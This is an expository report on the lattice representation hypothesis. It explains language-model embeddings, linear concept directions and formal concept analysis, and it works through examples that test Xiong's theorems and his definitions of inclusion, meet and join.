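# Lattice Structure in Language Model Embeddings

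## What are a concept lattice, a meet and a join, and what is an embedding?

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that the vectors inside large language models encode a concept lattice. A concept lattice orders concepts from general to specific. Any two concepts in it have a meet, their most general common subconcept, and a join, their most specific common superconcept. The hypothesis combines two older lines of work. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents features as directions in its vector spaces. Formal concept analysis is a branch of applied mathematics that derives a hierarchy of concepts from a table of objects and their attributes.

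### From text to vectors and back

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a number between 1 and V, the size of the vocabulary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes the next step as a lookup in a table with V rows and d columns. Each row is a vector, or list, of d real numbers and is the input embedding of one token. Training sets the table's entries along with the rest of the model. Apart from any information about position, a token has the same input embedding in every sentence.

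Context enters in the layers that follow. In the notation of *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), the input embedding is the first hidden state, h⁰, and layer i computes an update and adds it:

hⁱ⁺¹ = hⁱ + Fⁱ(hⁱ)

Each update has two parts, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. An attention block gathers information from the current and earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward block then transforms the result at each position separately. The hidden state for "bat" in a sentence about vampires can therefore end up far from the one for "bat" in a sentence about cricket, although both began as the same row of the table.

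After the last layer the model has to turn a vector back into a word. A second matrix holds an unembedding vector for every token in the vocabulary. Some models "tie" the two matrices, which means that they use one matrix for both jobs, while others learn them separately. Write λ(x) for the final hidden state that the model computes from a context x, and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of a token y. The score of y is the inner product λ(x)·γ(y): multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The softmax function then makes probabilities out of the scores:

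P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

In an example with invented numbers, the context "The sparrow can" has the vector (2, 1), and the vocabulary consists of "fly" with unembedding vector (1, 0), "swim" with (0, 1) and "the" with (0, 0). The scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

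The word "embedding" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, call λ(x) the embedding of a context, and Xiong calls it a context embedding. Both mean a hidden state at the end of the network, not a row of the input embedding table. This matters when comparing results, because a pattern among the unembedding vectors of single tokens may not appear among the hidden states of whole phrases.

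### Directions as features

Word vectors provided the best-known early evidence that directions carry meaning. Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013 that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests that a single gender vector leads from each male word to its female counterpart. Later results were less consistent than this example. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reached 75% accuracy on analogies of this sort but less than 30% on a larger collection. The name "linear representation hypothesis" caught on after Elhage and colleagues stated in 2022 that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

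Park and colleagues distinguish three interpretations of the claim that a concept is a direction. In the subspace interpretation, the differences between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", all point in the same direction. In the measurement interpretation, a linear probe, a simple model that takes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, can detect the concept. In the intervention interpretation, adding a vector to the hidden state changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts.

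The second reading follows from the first in one step. Suppose the next word must be either "king" or "queen". Under the softmax, the log-odds for "queen" are λ·γ(queen) − λ·γ(king), which equals λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If that difference is a positive multiple α of a common gender direction γ̄, the log-odds are α(λ·γ̄). α may vary between word pairs, but all pairs share the direction γ̄. A similar argument covers intervention. Adding a vector to λ does not change the odds between "king" and its French equivalent "roi" if the vector's inner product with the English-to-French direction is zero.

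The training objective does not determine the angles between concept vectors. Park and colleagues point out that multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A leaves all probabilities unchanged, because the two changes cancel in the inner product. Adding the same constant vector to all unembeddings also leaves the probabilities unchanged. The objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it cannot distinguish between versions of the space that have different lengths and angles. Park and colleagues propose measuring angles with a "causal inner product", which makes concepts that can vary freely of one another, such as language and gender, perpendicular. They estimate it from the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026)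 goes further and argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. Several experiments count against the strong version. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. In the models they examined in 2025, Merullo and colleagues also found no linear form for relations whose terms seldom appear together in training text, such as a company and its chief executive. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are linear, universal and disentangled directions "almost certainly false" for transformers, but says that many features come close enough to this for linear methods to be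 useful.

The weak version has the opposite problem, because almost nothing could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name the model, layer, feature and data. A 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model trained on Othello games shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear probes for "black disc" and "white disc" were right only 62 to 75% of the time, whereas probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues also insist on separating whether a probe can decode a feature from a layer from whether the model uses that feature to produce its output. Researchers often conflate these two questions, but probing alone can test only the first. There is also a gap between theory and experiment, because the proofs concern the last layer, while the clearest linear structure tends to appear in the middle layers.

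For concept lattices, the relevant features are attributes such as "can fly". An attribute direction is a vector along which objects that have the attribute project further than objects that lack it. The direction and a threshold together divide the space into two half-spaces, and the lattice hypothesis builds on this division. A layer is unlikely to run out of room for attributes, because *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can hold, and later computation can still read off linearly, may grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

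### Orders, trees and lattices

A partial order on a set is a relation ≤ with three properties: a ≤ a for every element a; if a ≤ b and b ≤ a, then a = b; and if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c. The order is "partial" because two elements may be incomparable. For concepts, ≤ stands for subsumption, the is-a relation. For example, sparrow ≤ bird because every sparrow is a bird, while sparrow and trout are incomparable.

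A tree is a partial order with a single top element in which the elements above each element form a chain. For example, sparrow, bird, vertebrate and animal form a chain. No element of a tree has two parents, so a concept like "pet dog" can be under both "pet" and "dog" only if one of them is under the other.

A lattice is a partial order in which every pair of elements has a meet and a join. The meet of a and b, written a ∧ b, is an element below both that is also above every other element below both. The join, written a ∨ b, is an element above both that is also below every other element above both. For example, if whole numbers are ordered by divisibility, the meet of 12 and 18 is their greatest common divisor, 6, and their join is their least common multiple, 36.

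Many orders are not lattices. Suppose "dog" and "cat" are each below both "pet" and "carnivore", and the order contains no other concepts. "Dog" and "cat" have two common superconcepts, but neither is below the other, so there is no most specific one and the pair has no join. Similarly, "pet" and "carnivore" have no meet because neither of their two common subconcepts is above the other. Adding "carnivorous pet" between the two levels would provide both the missing join and the missing meet. The order would still need a top concept as the join of "pet" and "carnivore", and a bottom concept as the meet of "dog" and "cat".

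Finite trees come closer to being lattices. Any two elements have a join, their lowest common ancestor, but siblings have no meet because nothing lies below both of them. Adding a single bottom element under everything makes the tree a lattice, but one with trivial meets, since any two incomparable concepts meet at the empty bottom. Evidence that a model preserves the structure of a tree of concepts is therefore weak evidence about meets.

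### Formal concept analysis

Rudolf Wille, a mathematician in Darmstadt, introduced formal concept analysis in 1981. In the founding paper, *Restructuring Lattice Theory* (1982, reprint 2009), he complained that lattice theory's connections to its surroundings were weakening, and he set out to interpret the theory "as concretely as possible". He started from the philosophical tradition in which a concept has an extension (the things that fall under it) and an intension (the attributes all those things share).

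Wille (2005), in *Formal Concept Analysis as Mathematical Theory of Concepts and Concept Hierarchies*, gives the definitions. A formal context consists of a set G of objects, a set M of attributes and a relation I that records which objects have which attributes. It amounts to a table with crosses in some of its cells. Two derivation operators, both written here with a prime, lead from one side of the table to the other:

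- For a set A of objects, A′ is the set of attributes that every object in A has.
- For a set B of attributes, B′ is the set of objects that have every attribute in B.

Adding objects to a set never adds to the attributes they all share, so the operators reverse inclusion. Applying both in turn to a set of attributes B gives its closure, B″, which contains B and any other attributes shared by every object that has all the attributes in B. Taking the closure again adds no more attributes.

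One of Wille's tables, which describes seven triangles with eight adjectives, gives an example of closure. The set {equilateral} is not closed, because every equilateral triangle in the table is also equiangular, isosceles, acute and oblique (that is, without a right angle). Its closure contains all five adjectives. Closing a set adds every adjective that the set implies in the table, whether or not anyone intended the implication.

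A formal concept is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A. The set A is the extent and B is the intent, and each determines the other exactly. One concept lies below another when its extent is contained in the other's, or equivalently when its intent contains the other's. For concepts (A₁, B₁) and (A₂, B₂), Wille's Basic Theorem gives:

- The meet has the extent A₁ ∩ A₂ and the intent (B₁ ∪ B₂)″.
- The join has the extent (A₁ ∪ A₂)″ and the intent B₁ ∩ B₂.

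The meet of two concepts combines their intents and then closes the result, while their join keeps only the attributes that the two intents share.

The theorem also states that the formal concepts of any context form a complete lattice, which means that every set of concepts, not just every pair, has a meet and a join. An extent consists of all objects that have every attribute on some list. The objects shared by a collection of extents are therefore exactly those that have every attribute on the combined lists, so the overlap is itself an extent, and it is the meet. The join is the smallest extent that contains every extent in the collection. It is the overlap of all the extents that do so, and at least one does because the set of all objects is an extent.

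This argument applies to any table of objects and attributes, so even a table whose crosses were placed by coin toss yields a complete lattice. Conversely, every complete lattice is the concept lattice of some table. We can therefore learn about the objects only from which lattice their table yields, not from the fact that it yields one.

### Four animals

A small invented context is enough to watch the operations at work.

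| | flies | has feathers | swims |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | × | × | |
| penguin | | × | × |
| bat | × | | |
| trout | | | × |

To find the formal concepts, take each of the eight subsets of the three attributes, look up the objects that have all of them, and check whether those objects share anything more. Seven subsets pass:

| Concept | Extent | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| top | sparrow, penguin, bat, trout | none |
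| "flies" | sparrow, bat | flies |
| "has feathers" | sparrow, penguin | has feathers |
| "swims" | penguin, trout | swims |
| sparrow | sparrow | flies, has feathers |
| penguin | penguin | has feathers, swims |
| bottom | none | flies, has feathers, swims |

Only the subset {flies, swims} fails. No animal in the table does both, and an empty set of objects trivially shares every attribute, so the closure adds "has feathers" and gives the bottom concept. Bat and trout don't have concepts of their own either. The smallest concept that contains the bat is "flies", because the table lists no other attribute for bats.

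The meet of the concepts "flies" and "has feathers" is the sparrow concept. Combining their intents gives {flies, has feathers}, which is already closed, and the sparrow is the only animal with both attributes. The join of the sparrow and penguin concepts is the concept "has feathers", because that is the only attribute their intents, {flies, has feathers} and {has feathers, swims}, have in common. This concept serves as "bird" here, although that word doesn't appear in the table. The sparrow concept has two parents, "flies" and "has feathers", so this order is not a tree.

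The join of two concepts can include objects that belong to neither, so it differs from "or". The animals that have feathers or swim are the sparrow, the penguin and the trout. These three share no attribute, so the closure of the set contains every animal, including the bat, which neither has feathers nor swims. The join of "has feathers" and "swims" is therefore the top concept.

Because of this, a concept lattice can break the distributive law, a ∧ (b ∨ c) = (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c), which always holds for intersection and union of sets. Let a be "flies", b be "has feathers" and c be "swims".

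- On the left side, b ∨ c is the top concept, and the meet of "flies" with the top is "flies", whose extent is the sparrow and the bat.
- On the right side, a ∧ b is the sparrow concept and a ∧ c is the bottom, and their join is the sparrow concept.

The two sides differ by the bat, which the closure let back in on the left.

These results depend on which animals are in the table, and adding one can change the algebra even though the attributes keep their meanings. If we add a duck, which flies, swims and has feathers, the meet of "flies" and "swims" becomes the concept of the duck. The closure still adds "has feathers", but this now reflects a fact about the data: everything in the table that both flies and swims has feathers. If we instead add a flying fish and count its gliding as flight, the set {flies, swims} is closed, the lattice grows to eight concepts, and the distributive law holds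 throughout.

### WordNet

Researchers studying concept hierarchies need an outside standard for which concepts fall under which, and they usually use WordNet, a hand-compiled lexical database of English. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into synsets. Xiong gives the example of a synset containing "German shepherd", "German shepherd dog", "German police dog" and "alsatian". Is-a relations connect each noun synset to more general synsets, called hypernyms, and more specific ones, called hyponyms. A synset may have more than one hypernym, so the hierarchy need not be a tree.

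Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, used WordNet data to estimate vectors for more than 900 hierarchically related concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. Xiong tested the lattice hypothesis on WordNet concepts from domains such as animals, plants and food. WordNet records that a sparrow is a bird, but it lacks the table of attributes that formal concept analysis also requires, with columns such as "has feathers". Anyone who wants to build a concept lattice over WordNet entries must get the attributes from somewhere else.

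## What does the lattice representation hypothesis claim?

Xiong proposes deriving the missing table of attributes from the language model itself. Each object is a point in the model's vector space, and each attribute is a direction with a threshold. An object gets a cross in an attribute's column if its point lies past the threshold along that direction. Formal concept analysis then turns the table into a concept lattice. *From Tokens to Lattices* (Xiong and Staab, 2025) had already connected formal concept analysis with masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words.

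### From directions to a table

Each object has a vector v, and each attribute has a direction d and a threshold τ. In the ideal case, the object has the attribute exactly when v·d ≥ τ. In the tests, Xiong computes the vector of a WordNet entry by averaging final-layer hidden states over the tokens of each name and then over the entry's synonyms.

In practice the projections of objects with and without an attribute overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Xiong therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with a "soft incidence", a degree of membership between 0 and 1:

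P(object has attribute) = σ(α(v·d − τ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The logistic function σ equals one half at the boundary and approaches 0 on one side and 1 on the other. The parameter α > 0 sets how steeply it rises. We can recover a table of crosses by choosing a confidence level δ between 0 and 1 and entering a cross wherever P ≥ δ.

The four animals from the earlier example fit into two dimensions. Let the directions be (1, 0) for "flies", (0, 1) for "has feathers" and (−1, 0) for "swims", each with a threshold of 1. With α = 1, the invented vectors in the second column give these values of P:

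| | vector | flies | has feathers | swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | (2, 2) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| penguin | (−2, 2) | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| bat | (2, 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| trout | (−2, 0) | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

For example, the projection for the sparrow and "flies" is 2, which is 1 past the threshold, and σ(1) is about 0.73. A cut at δ = 0.5 reproduces the original table of crosses and its seven formal concepts.

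Changing the threshold δ changes the lattice. At δ = 0.04 every cell gets a cross, and the lattice has a single concept. At δ = 0.2 all four animals count as feathered, and the lattice has four concepts. At δ = 0.8 no cell gets a cross, and the lattice has only a top and a bottom. Xiong notes that raising δ removes crosses and "typically" makes the lattice coarser, but in this example the number of concepts rises from one to four to seven before falling to two.

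The logistic function has less to do here than it seems. P ≥ δ holds exactly when

v·d ≥ τ + (1/α) ln(δ/(1 − δ)),

which is another hard threshold, moved by the same amount for every attribute. At δ = 0.5 it does not move at all. Xiong writes that α has no effect on the order-theoretic conclusions. That is correct for the conclusion that a lattice exists, but unless δ is 0.5, α affects which lattice it is. With δ = 0.8, doubling α to 2 lifts the values of 0.73 to 0.88 and brings all seven concepts back.

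### Attributes or instances

Xiong presents the construction as a different view of what a concept is. Park et al. associate each attribute, such as "mammal", with the set of vocabulary tokens that have it, including "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One attribute is subordinate to another if its set of tokens lies inside the other's. Xiong calls this an extensional view and objects that it leaves out the attributes that ground the category. In his intensional view, a concept is a set of attributes, represented by the region where their half-spaces overlap. He defines "bird" by flying, having feathers and laying eggs, and "eagle" by these attributes plus hunting. Each added attribute narrows the region, so the region for "eagle" lies inside the region for "bird".

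The two views are closer than this suggests. Park et al. define a concept as a hidden variable that the context influences and that in turn influences the output, and they use sets of tokens only to define the hierarchy. They also prove that if a direction represents an attribute in their sense, then with a suitable origin, all tokens with the attribute have the same positive projection onto that direction and all other tokens have a projection of zero. Any threshold between those two values separates the two groups of tokens, so Park et al.'s attributes are half-spaces too. In formal concept analysis, ordering concepts by extent or by intent also gives the same lattice.

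A region has an advantage over a list of instances because it can also be used to classify objects that were not in the table. It can also represent a combination that has no word of its own. In Xiong's illustration, "bird of prey" is the overlap of the regions for "bird" and "predator".

A fixed list of defining attributes has the disadvantage of excluding exceptions. If flying is on the list for birds, a penguin is not a bird. Formal concept analysis avoids this by computing the list from the objects. The intent of a set of birds is the attributes they all share, so it omits flying if the set includes a penguin. Formal concept analysis also merges attributes that a region would keep separate. If exactly the same animals in a table have hearts and kidneys, the two attributes belong to one formal concept, even though their directions may differ and define different half-spaces.

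### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Xiong's Theorem 1, "Existence of Lattice Geometry", starts from a finite set of object vectors and a finite set of attribute directions, with one threshold for each direction. For any α > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, the table with crosses exactly where P ≥ δ has formal concepts that form a complete lattice when ordered by inclusion of their extents.

The proof starts from the fact that a set of objects A lies inside B′ exactly when the set of attributes B lies inside A′, since both mean that every object in A has every attribute in B. From this Xiong derives the properties of closure and then the formulas for meet and join. Little of this concerns language models. Xiong writes that the scoring serves only to produce the table, and that once the table is fixed the statement "becomes a standard FCA result". This result is the part of Wille's Basic Theorem that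 holds for every table.

The proof does not depend on the dimension of the space, the training of the model or the meaning of the attributes, and any number can serve as a threshold. The theorem therefore also holds for the vectors of an untrained network and for vectors of random numbers. If the sparrow and the trout in the example above exchanged vectors, the construction would yield a lattice of the same shape, but it would assign flying and feathers to the trout and swimming to the sparrow.

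*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) applies the same guarantee to sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal vectors using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. The relation pairs each human concept with the neurons that cover its whole region. With d neurons, there are at most 2ᵈ formal concepts, which also form a complete lattice.

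The hypothesis is therefore interesting only as an empirical claim that the lattice obtained from a trained model matches the concepts people use. The directions and thresholds must put the crosses in the right cells, and the resulting order must agree with real is-a relations. Theorem 1 would still hold even if a model failed at either. Xiong's experiments provide evidence about this claim, not about the theorem. In them, thresholded directions recovered the attributes with average F1 scores of about 70 to 83%. The F1 score combines the share of predicted crosses that are correct with the share of true crosses found. The abstract on the ICLR conference website, under the title *The Hidden Lattice Geometry of LLMs*, makes the distinction less clear by beginning "We uncover" where the published paper has "We propose".

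Even a table without errors can produce a lattice that looks little like a human taxonomy, because every closed set of attributes defines a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. In *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) build lattices from tables of image classes and their attributes, and the lattice for one of their datasets has 26 levels. They observe that the features image networks learn rarely line up with explicit semantic hierarchies, so they use the lattice as a training signal rather than expecting a network to find such a structure unaided. General attributes supervise early layers, and specific ones supervise later layers.

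### Moving every threshold to zero

An attribute with a nonzero threshold has a boundary that does not pass through the origin. Proposition 1 gives a condition under which shifting all the object vectors by the same vector makes every boundary pass through the origin, which simplifies the geometry.

Suppose there are k attributes in a space of d dimensions. Stack their directions as the rows of a matrix D and their thresholds as a vector τ. If some vector c solves Dc = τ, then c·dᵢ = τᵢ for every attribute i, and so

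(v − c)·dᵢ = v·dᵢ − τᵢ.

If we subtract c from every object vector, each test checks whether the projection is at least zero, and every value of P stays the same. The region of a concept is then a convex cone with its tip at the origin, so it contains every positive multiple of any point in it.

A solution exists when τ lies in the column space of D, meaning that some weighted sum of the columns of D equals τ. (Xiong's appendix prints "rowspace" here, which must be a slip.) If the attribute directions are linearly independent, the columns of D span all k dimensions, so a solution exists for any thresholds. Independence requires the hidden states to have at least as many dimensions as there are attributes. Xiong's experiments meet this requirement, since his datasets have 60 to 184 attributes and the models' hidden states have several thousand dimensions. When there are more dimensions than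 attributes, many shifts work. They differ only by vectors perpendicular to all the attribute directions, which don't change any projection.

The condition fails in the two-dimensional animal example. The three directions cannot be independent in a plane, and no shift works because "flies" requires the first coordinate of c to be 1 while "swims" requires it to be −1. If we moved both boundaries to the origin, every point in the plane would count as flying or swimming, so the plane could not represent an ostrich, which does neither. Adding a third dimension solves the problem. If we change the direction of "swims" to (−1, 0, 1) and give every animal a third coordinate of 0, all projections stay the same and c = (1, 1, 2) absorbs all three thresholds.

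If the directions are independent, Dx can take any value as x ranges over the space, so every combination of present and absent attributes has its own region. For example, there is a region for animals that fly and swim but have no feathers, whether or not any animal occupies it. A rule such as "everything that flies and swims has feathers" can therefore come only from where the objects lie among the half-spaces, so the arrangement of half-spaces alone does not determine the concept lattice.

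### Scoring inclusion by degrees

A single wrong cell in the table can change an exact lattice. If the model wrongly marks the trout as having feathers, every swimming animal in the table of four animals now has feathers, and the lattice loses one of its seven concepts. Larger tables are very likely to contain errors. With 100 attributes, if each cell is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that a whole row is right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Xiong therefore scores how far one concept falls under another instead of comparing lattices exactly.

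The score uses projection profiles. The profile of a concept A lists its average projection on each attribute direction. If A has n vectors v₁, …, vₙ, its entry for attribute m is

a(m) = (1/n) Σ vᵢ·d(m), where the sum runs over the n vectors.

Xiong describes the profile as a continuous counterpart of an intent. He then rescales each profile to unit length, so that its squared entries add up to 1. For concepts A and B with profiles a and b, the inclusion score is

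Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ φ(b(m)) σ(a(m)) / Σ φ(b(m)), where φ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) and both sums run over the attributes.

This score is an average of A's degrees of membership in the attributes, with weights determined by B. φ(x) is close to x for large positive x and close to zero for large negative x, so when the projections are large, the score is roughly the share of B's attributes that A also has, weighted by their strength in B. "Sparrow" and "bird" should both score near 1 for inclusion in "bird".

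Unit length prevents the projections from being large. If 100 squared entries add up to 1, a typical entry is about 0.1 in size. Take a balanced concept with 50 entries of +0.1 and 50 of −0.1. The degrees of membership are σ(0.1) = 0.525 and σ(−0.1) = 0.475, and the weights are φ(0.1) = 0.744 and φ(−0.1) = 0.644. Its score for inclusion in itself is

(0.744 × 0.525 + 0.644 × 0.475) / (0.744 + 0.644) ≈ 0.502.

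The concept scores 0.498 for inclusion in its opposite, which has every sign reversed. No unit-length profile can score above σ(1), about 0.73, because none of its entries can exceed 1.

A narrow range would not matter much if the scores came out in the right order, since a classifier can put its cut-off anywhere. To see what determines the order, replace the two functions by their approximations near zero, σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4 and φ(x) ≈ ln 2 + x/2. Write ā and b̄ for the mean entries of the two profiles and mean(ab) for the mean of the products a(m)b(m). The first approximation gives

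score ≈ 1/2 + (1/4) Σ φ(b(m)) a(m) / Σ φ(b(m)).

Inserting the second and dropping products of three or more entries gives

score ≈ 1/2 + ā/4 + 0.18 × (mean(ab) − ā b̄), where 0.18 is 1/(8 ln 2).

The last term measures similarity and is the same for "A in B" as for "B in A". With 100 attributes, it cannot exceed about 0.0018, while the term before it, which depends on A alone, can reach 0.025. Subtracting the score for "B in A" from the score for "A in B" cancels the similarity terms and leaves (ā − b̄)/4. Which concept counts as narrower therefore depends almost entirely on which has the higher mean projection.

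This is partly reasonable, because a narrower concept has more attributes in its intent and should have more positive projections. But the mean projection doesn't reflect which attributes they are. Suppose each concept has +0.1 on the attributes in its intent and −0.1 on the rest. B has attributes 1 to 50. C has attributes 1 to 52, so it has all of B's and two more. E has attributes 26 to 85, which gives it 60 attributes but only half of B's. The middle column of the next table gives the exact scores, and the last column repeats the calculation with entries of +5 and −5 and no rescaling.

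| | B's attributes it has | entries ±0.1 | entries ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B in B | 50 of 50 | 0.5018 | 0.992 |
| C in B | 50 of 50 | 0.5027 | 0.992 |
| E in B | 25 of 50 | 0.5046 | 0.500 |

With unit-length profiles, E scores higher than C, a true subconcept of B, and higher than B itself. With the larger entries, the score works as intended. E drops to one half, and C in B scores 0.992, correctly above the 0.954 for B in C. How much Xiong's results on is-a relations show about shared attributes therefore depends on whether his code rescales the profiles as the paper prescribes.

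## What would meet and join be as operations on half-spaces?

The inclusion score compares two existing concepts, whereas meet and join each produce a new concept from two others. Xiong defines both as operations on regions of the vector space. The meet is the overlap of the two regions. The join is the smallest region that contains both, which is harder to define because it depends on which shapes count as regions. The paper's formulas for the join also conflict with its appendix.

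### Concepts as cones

Suppose a shift of the object vectors has moved every threshold to zero. For a set Y of attributes with directions d(m), Xiong defines the region

R(Y) = {v : v·d(m) ≥ 0 for every attribute m in Y}.

This overlap of half-spaces is a convex cone, so the sum of any two of its points is also in it. The empty set of attributes imposes no condition, so R(∅) is the whole space.

The four animals from the earlier table can be placed in three dimensions, with "flies" as the direction (1, 0, 0), "has feathers" as (0, 1, 0) and "swims" as (0, 0, 1). A point's coordinates are then its projections onto these directions. A coordinate of 1 stands for a cross in the table and −1 for an empty cell, so the sparrow is at (1, 1, −1), the penguin at (−1, 1, 1), the bat at (1, −1, −1) and the trout at (−1, −1, 1).

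If two concepts have the attribute sets Y and Z, their meet is

R(Y) ∩ R(Z) = R(Y ∪ Z),

because a point lies in both regions exactly when it satisfies both lists. For example, "flies" and "has feathers" meet in the region where the first two coordinates are non-negative, and the sparrow is the only one of the four animals there.

Wille's formula for the meet also closes the combined list, a step that R(Y ∪ Z) leaves out. Closing the list adds only attributes that all the table's objects in the region already have, so the region keeps those objects, but it gets smaller. For example, closing {flies, swims} adds "has feathers", which cuts the region in half. The removed half contains the point (1, −1, 1), where a flying fish would go.

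### Which region is the join?

Three regions could serve as the join of the concepts with attribute sets Y and Z:

- The union, R(Y) ∪ R(Z), contains the points that satisfy at least one of the two lists in full.
- The sum, R(Y) + R(Z), contains every point that we can get by adding a point of one region to a point of the other. It is the smallest convex cone that contains both regions.
- The shared-attribute region, R(Y ∩ Z), contains the points that satisfy every attribute that appears on both lists.

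The union lies inside the sum because both regions contain the zero vector, and adding zero to a point does not move it. The sum lies inside the shared-attribute region because the two points we add both have non-negative projections on the shared attributes, so their sum does too.

An emu shows how the union differs from the other two for the sparrow and penguin concepts. It has feathers but neither flies nor swims, so its place is (−1, 1, −1). The union excludes this point because it fails "flies" on the sparrow's list and "swims" on the penguin's. The sum contains it because it is halfway between (2, 1, −4) in the sparrow region and (−4, 1, 2) in the penguin region. The sum consists of all points whose second coordinate is non-negative, so it equals R({has feathers}), which matches the join in the concept lattice.

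The union is not convex because it contains two points but not the point halfway between them. Every R(Y) is convex, so no list of attributes describes this union, and it is not a concept in Xiong's sense.

The sum also matches the lattice for "has feathers" and "swims". Their join is the top concept, and the sum of their half-spaces is the whole space. For example, the sum includes the bat's point (1, −1, −1), which is outside both half-spaces but halfway between (1, 1, −3) in the "has feathers" half-space and (1, −3, 1) in the "swims" half-space.

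### Why independence makes the join exact

In both examples, the sum and the shared-attribute region are the same. This is true whenever the attribute directions are linearly independent, which can be proved using dual cones. The dual of a cone K, written K*, is the set of all vectors w with w·v ≥ 0 for every v in K. Each w in K* is the direction of a half-space through the origin that contains K.

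Let cone(Y) be the set of all sums Σ c(m)d(m) over m in Y in which no coefficient c(m) is negative. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, states that R(Y)* = cone(Y). If w is in cone(Y) and v is in R(Y), then w·v = Σ c(m)(d(m)·v), and no term is negative, so w is in R(Y)*. Conversely, if w is outside cone(Y), a flat boundary through the origin separates w from the cone, so there is a vector v with v·d(m) ≥ 0 for every m in Y but v·w < 0. This v is in R(Y) but outside the half-space of w, so w is not in R(Y)*.

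The proof then takes four steps:

1. A vector has non-negative inner products with all points of R(Y) + R(Z) exactly when it has them with all points of R(Y) and all points of R(Z). The dual of the sum is therefore cone(Y) ∩ cone(Z).
2. The dual of the shared-attribute region R(Y ∩ Z) is cone(Y ∩ Z), by Farkas' lemma.
3. If the directions are independent, there is only one way to write a vector as a combination of them. A vector that lies in both cone(Y) and cone(Z) can therefore use only directions that belong to both lists, so cone(Y) ∩ cone(Z) = cone(Y ∩ Z).
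4. The sum and the shared-attribute region therefore have the same dual. Finitely many half-spaces bound each of them, so each is closed, and a closed convex cone is the dual of its own dual. The two regions are equal.

Without independence, the sum can be smaller than the shared-attribute region. In a plane, let "flies" have the direction (1, 0), "hunts" (0, 1) and "is fast" (1, 1). Any point that satisfies the first two attributes also satisfies "is fast", because its dot product with (1, 1) is the sum of its two coordinates. The sum of R({flies, hunts}) and R({is fast}) is therefore the half-plane of "is fast". But the two lists have no attribute in common, so the shared-attribute region is the whole plane. If we first add the implied attribute to {flies, hunts}, the lists share "is fast", and the sum equals the shared-attribute region.

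Adding implied attributes does not always help. Suppose there are four attributes in three dimensions. One concept has the attributes with directions (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1), and another has those with directions (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, 1). Neither pair implies an attribute from the other, so there is nothing to add, and the concepts share no attributes. But each pair of directions adds up to (0, 0, 2), so every point in either region has a non-negative third coordinate. The sum of the two regions is the half-space of all points with a non-negative third coordinate, which none of the four attributes describes. If any convex cone may count as a concept, this half-space is the join. If concepts must be defined by the given attributes, as in formal concept analysis, the join is the whole space.

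### The conic hull in Definition 7

In Definition 7, Xiong describes the join of two concepts as "the most specific concept region that subsumes both" and sets it equal to the union of their regions. Xiong adds that the conic hull of the two concepts' attribute directions can approximate this union. In this report's notation, that hull is cone(Y ∪ Z), which by Farkas' lemma is the dual of the meet, R(Y ∪ Z).

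The hull also changes in the wrong direction. If we add an attribute to both lists, the two concepts become more specific, so their join should shrink or stay the same, but the hull can only grow or stay the same.

For the sparrow and the penguin, the hull of the three directions consists of the points with no negative coordinate. It contains a duck at (1, 1, 1), which belongs to the meet, but it does not contain the sparrow or the penguin, which any join must include. When directions are not perpendicular, the hull and the meet can be different sets of points, but the hull is still the dual of the meet.

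Changing one word would repair the definition, so that it takes the conic hull of the two *regions*. That hull is their sum, which for independent directions is exactly the join. Proposition 3 in Xiong's appendix already has the equivalent formula in terms of attributes. There, the join's intent is the intersection of the two intents, which corresponds to R(Y ∩ Z).

### Minimum and maximum

The experiments need graded versions of meet and join, because they work with projection profiles rather than exact regions. For concepts A and B with profiles a and b, Xiong defines the entries for each attribute m as

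- meet: min{a(m), b(m)}
- join: max{a(m), b(m)}

He calls these fuzzy-logic combinations. In fuzzy logic, where statements have degrees of truth, the minimum commonly stands for "and" and the maximum for "or".

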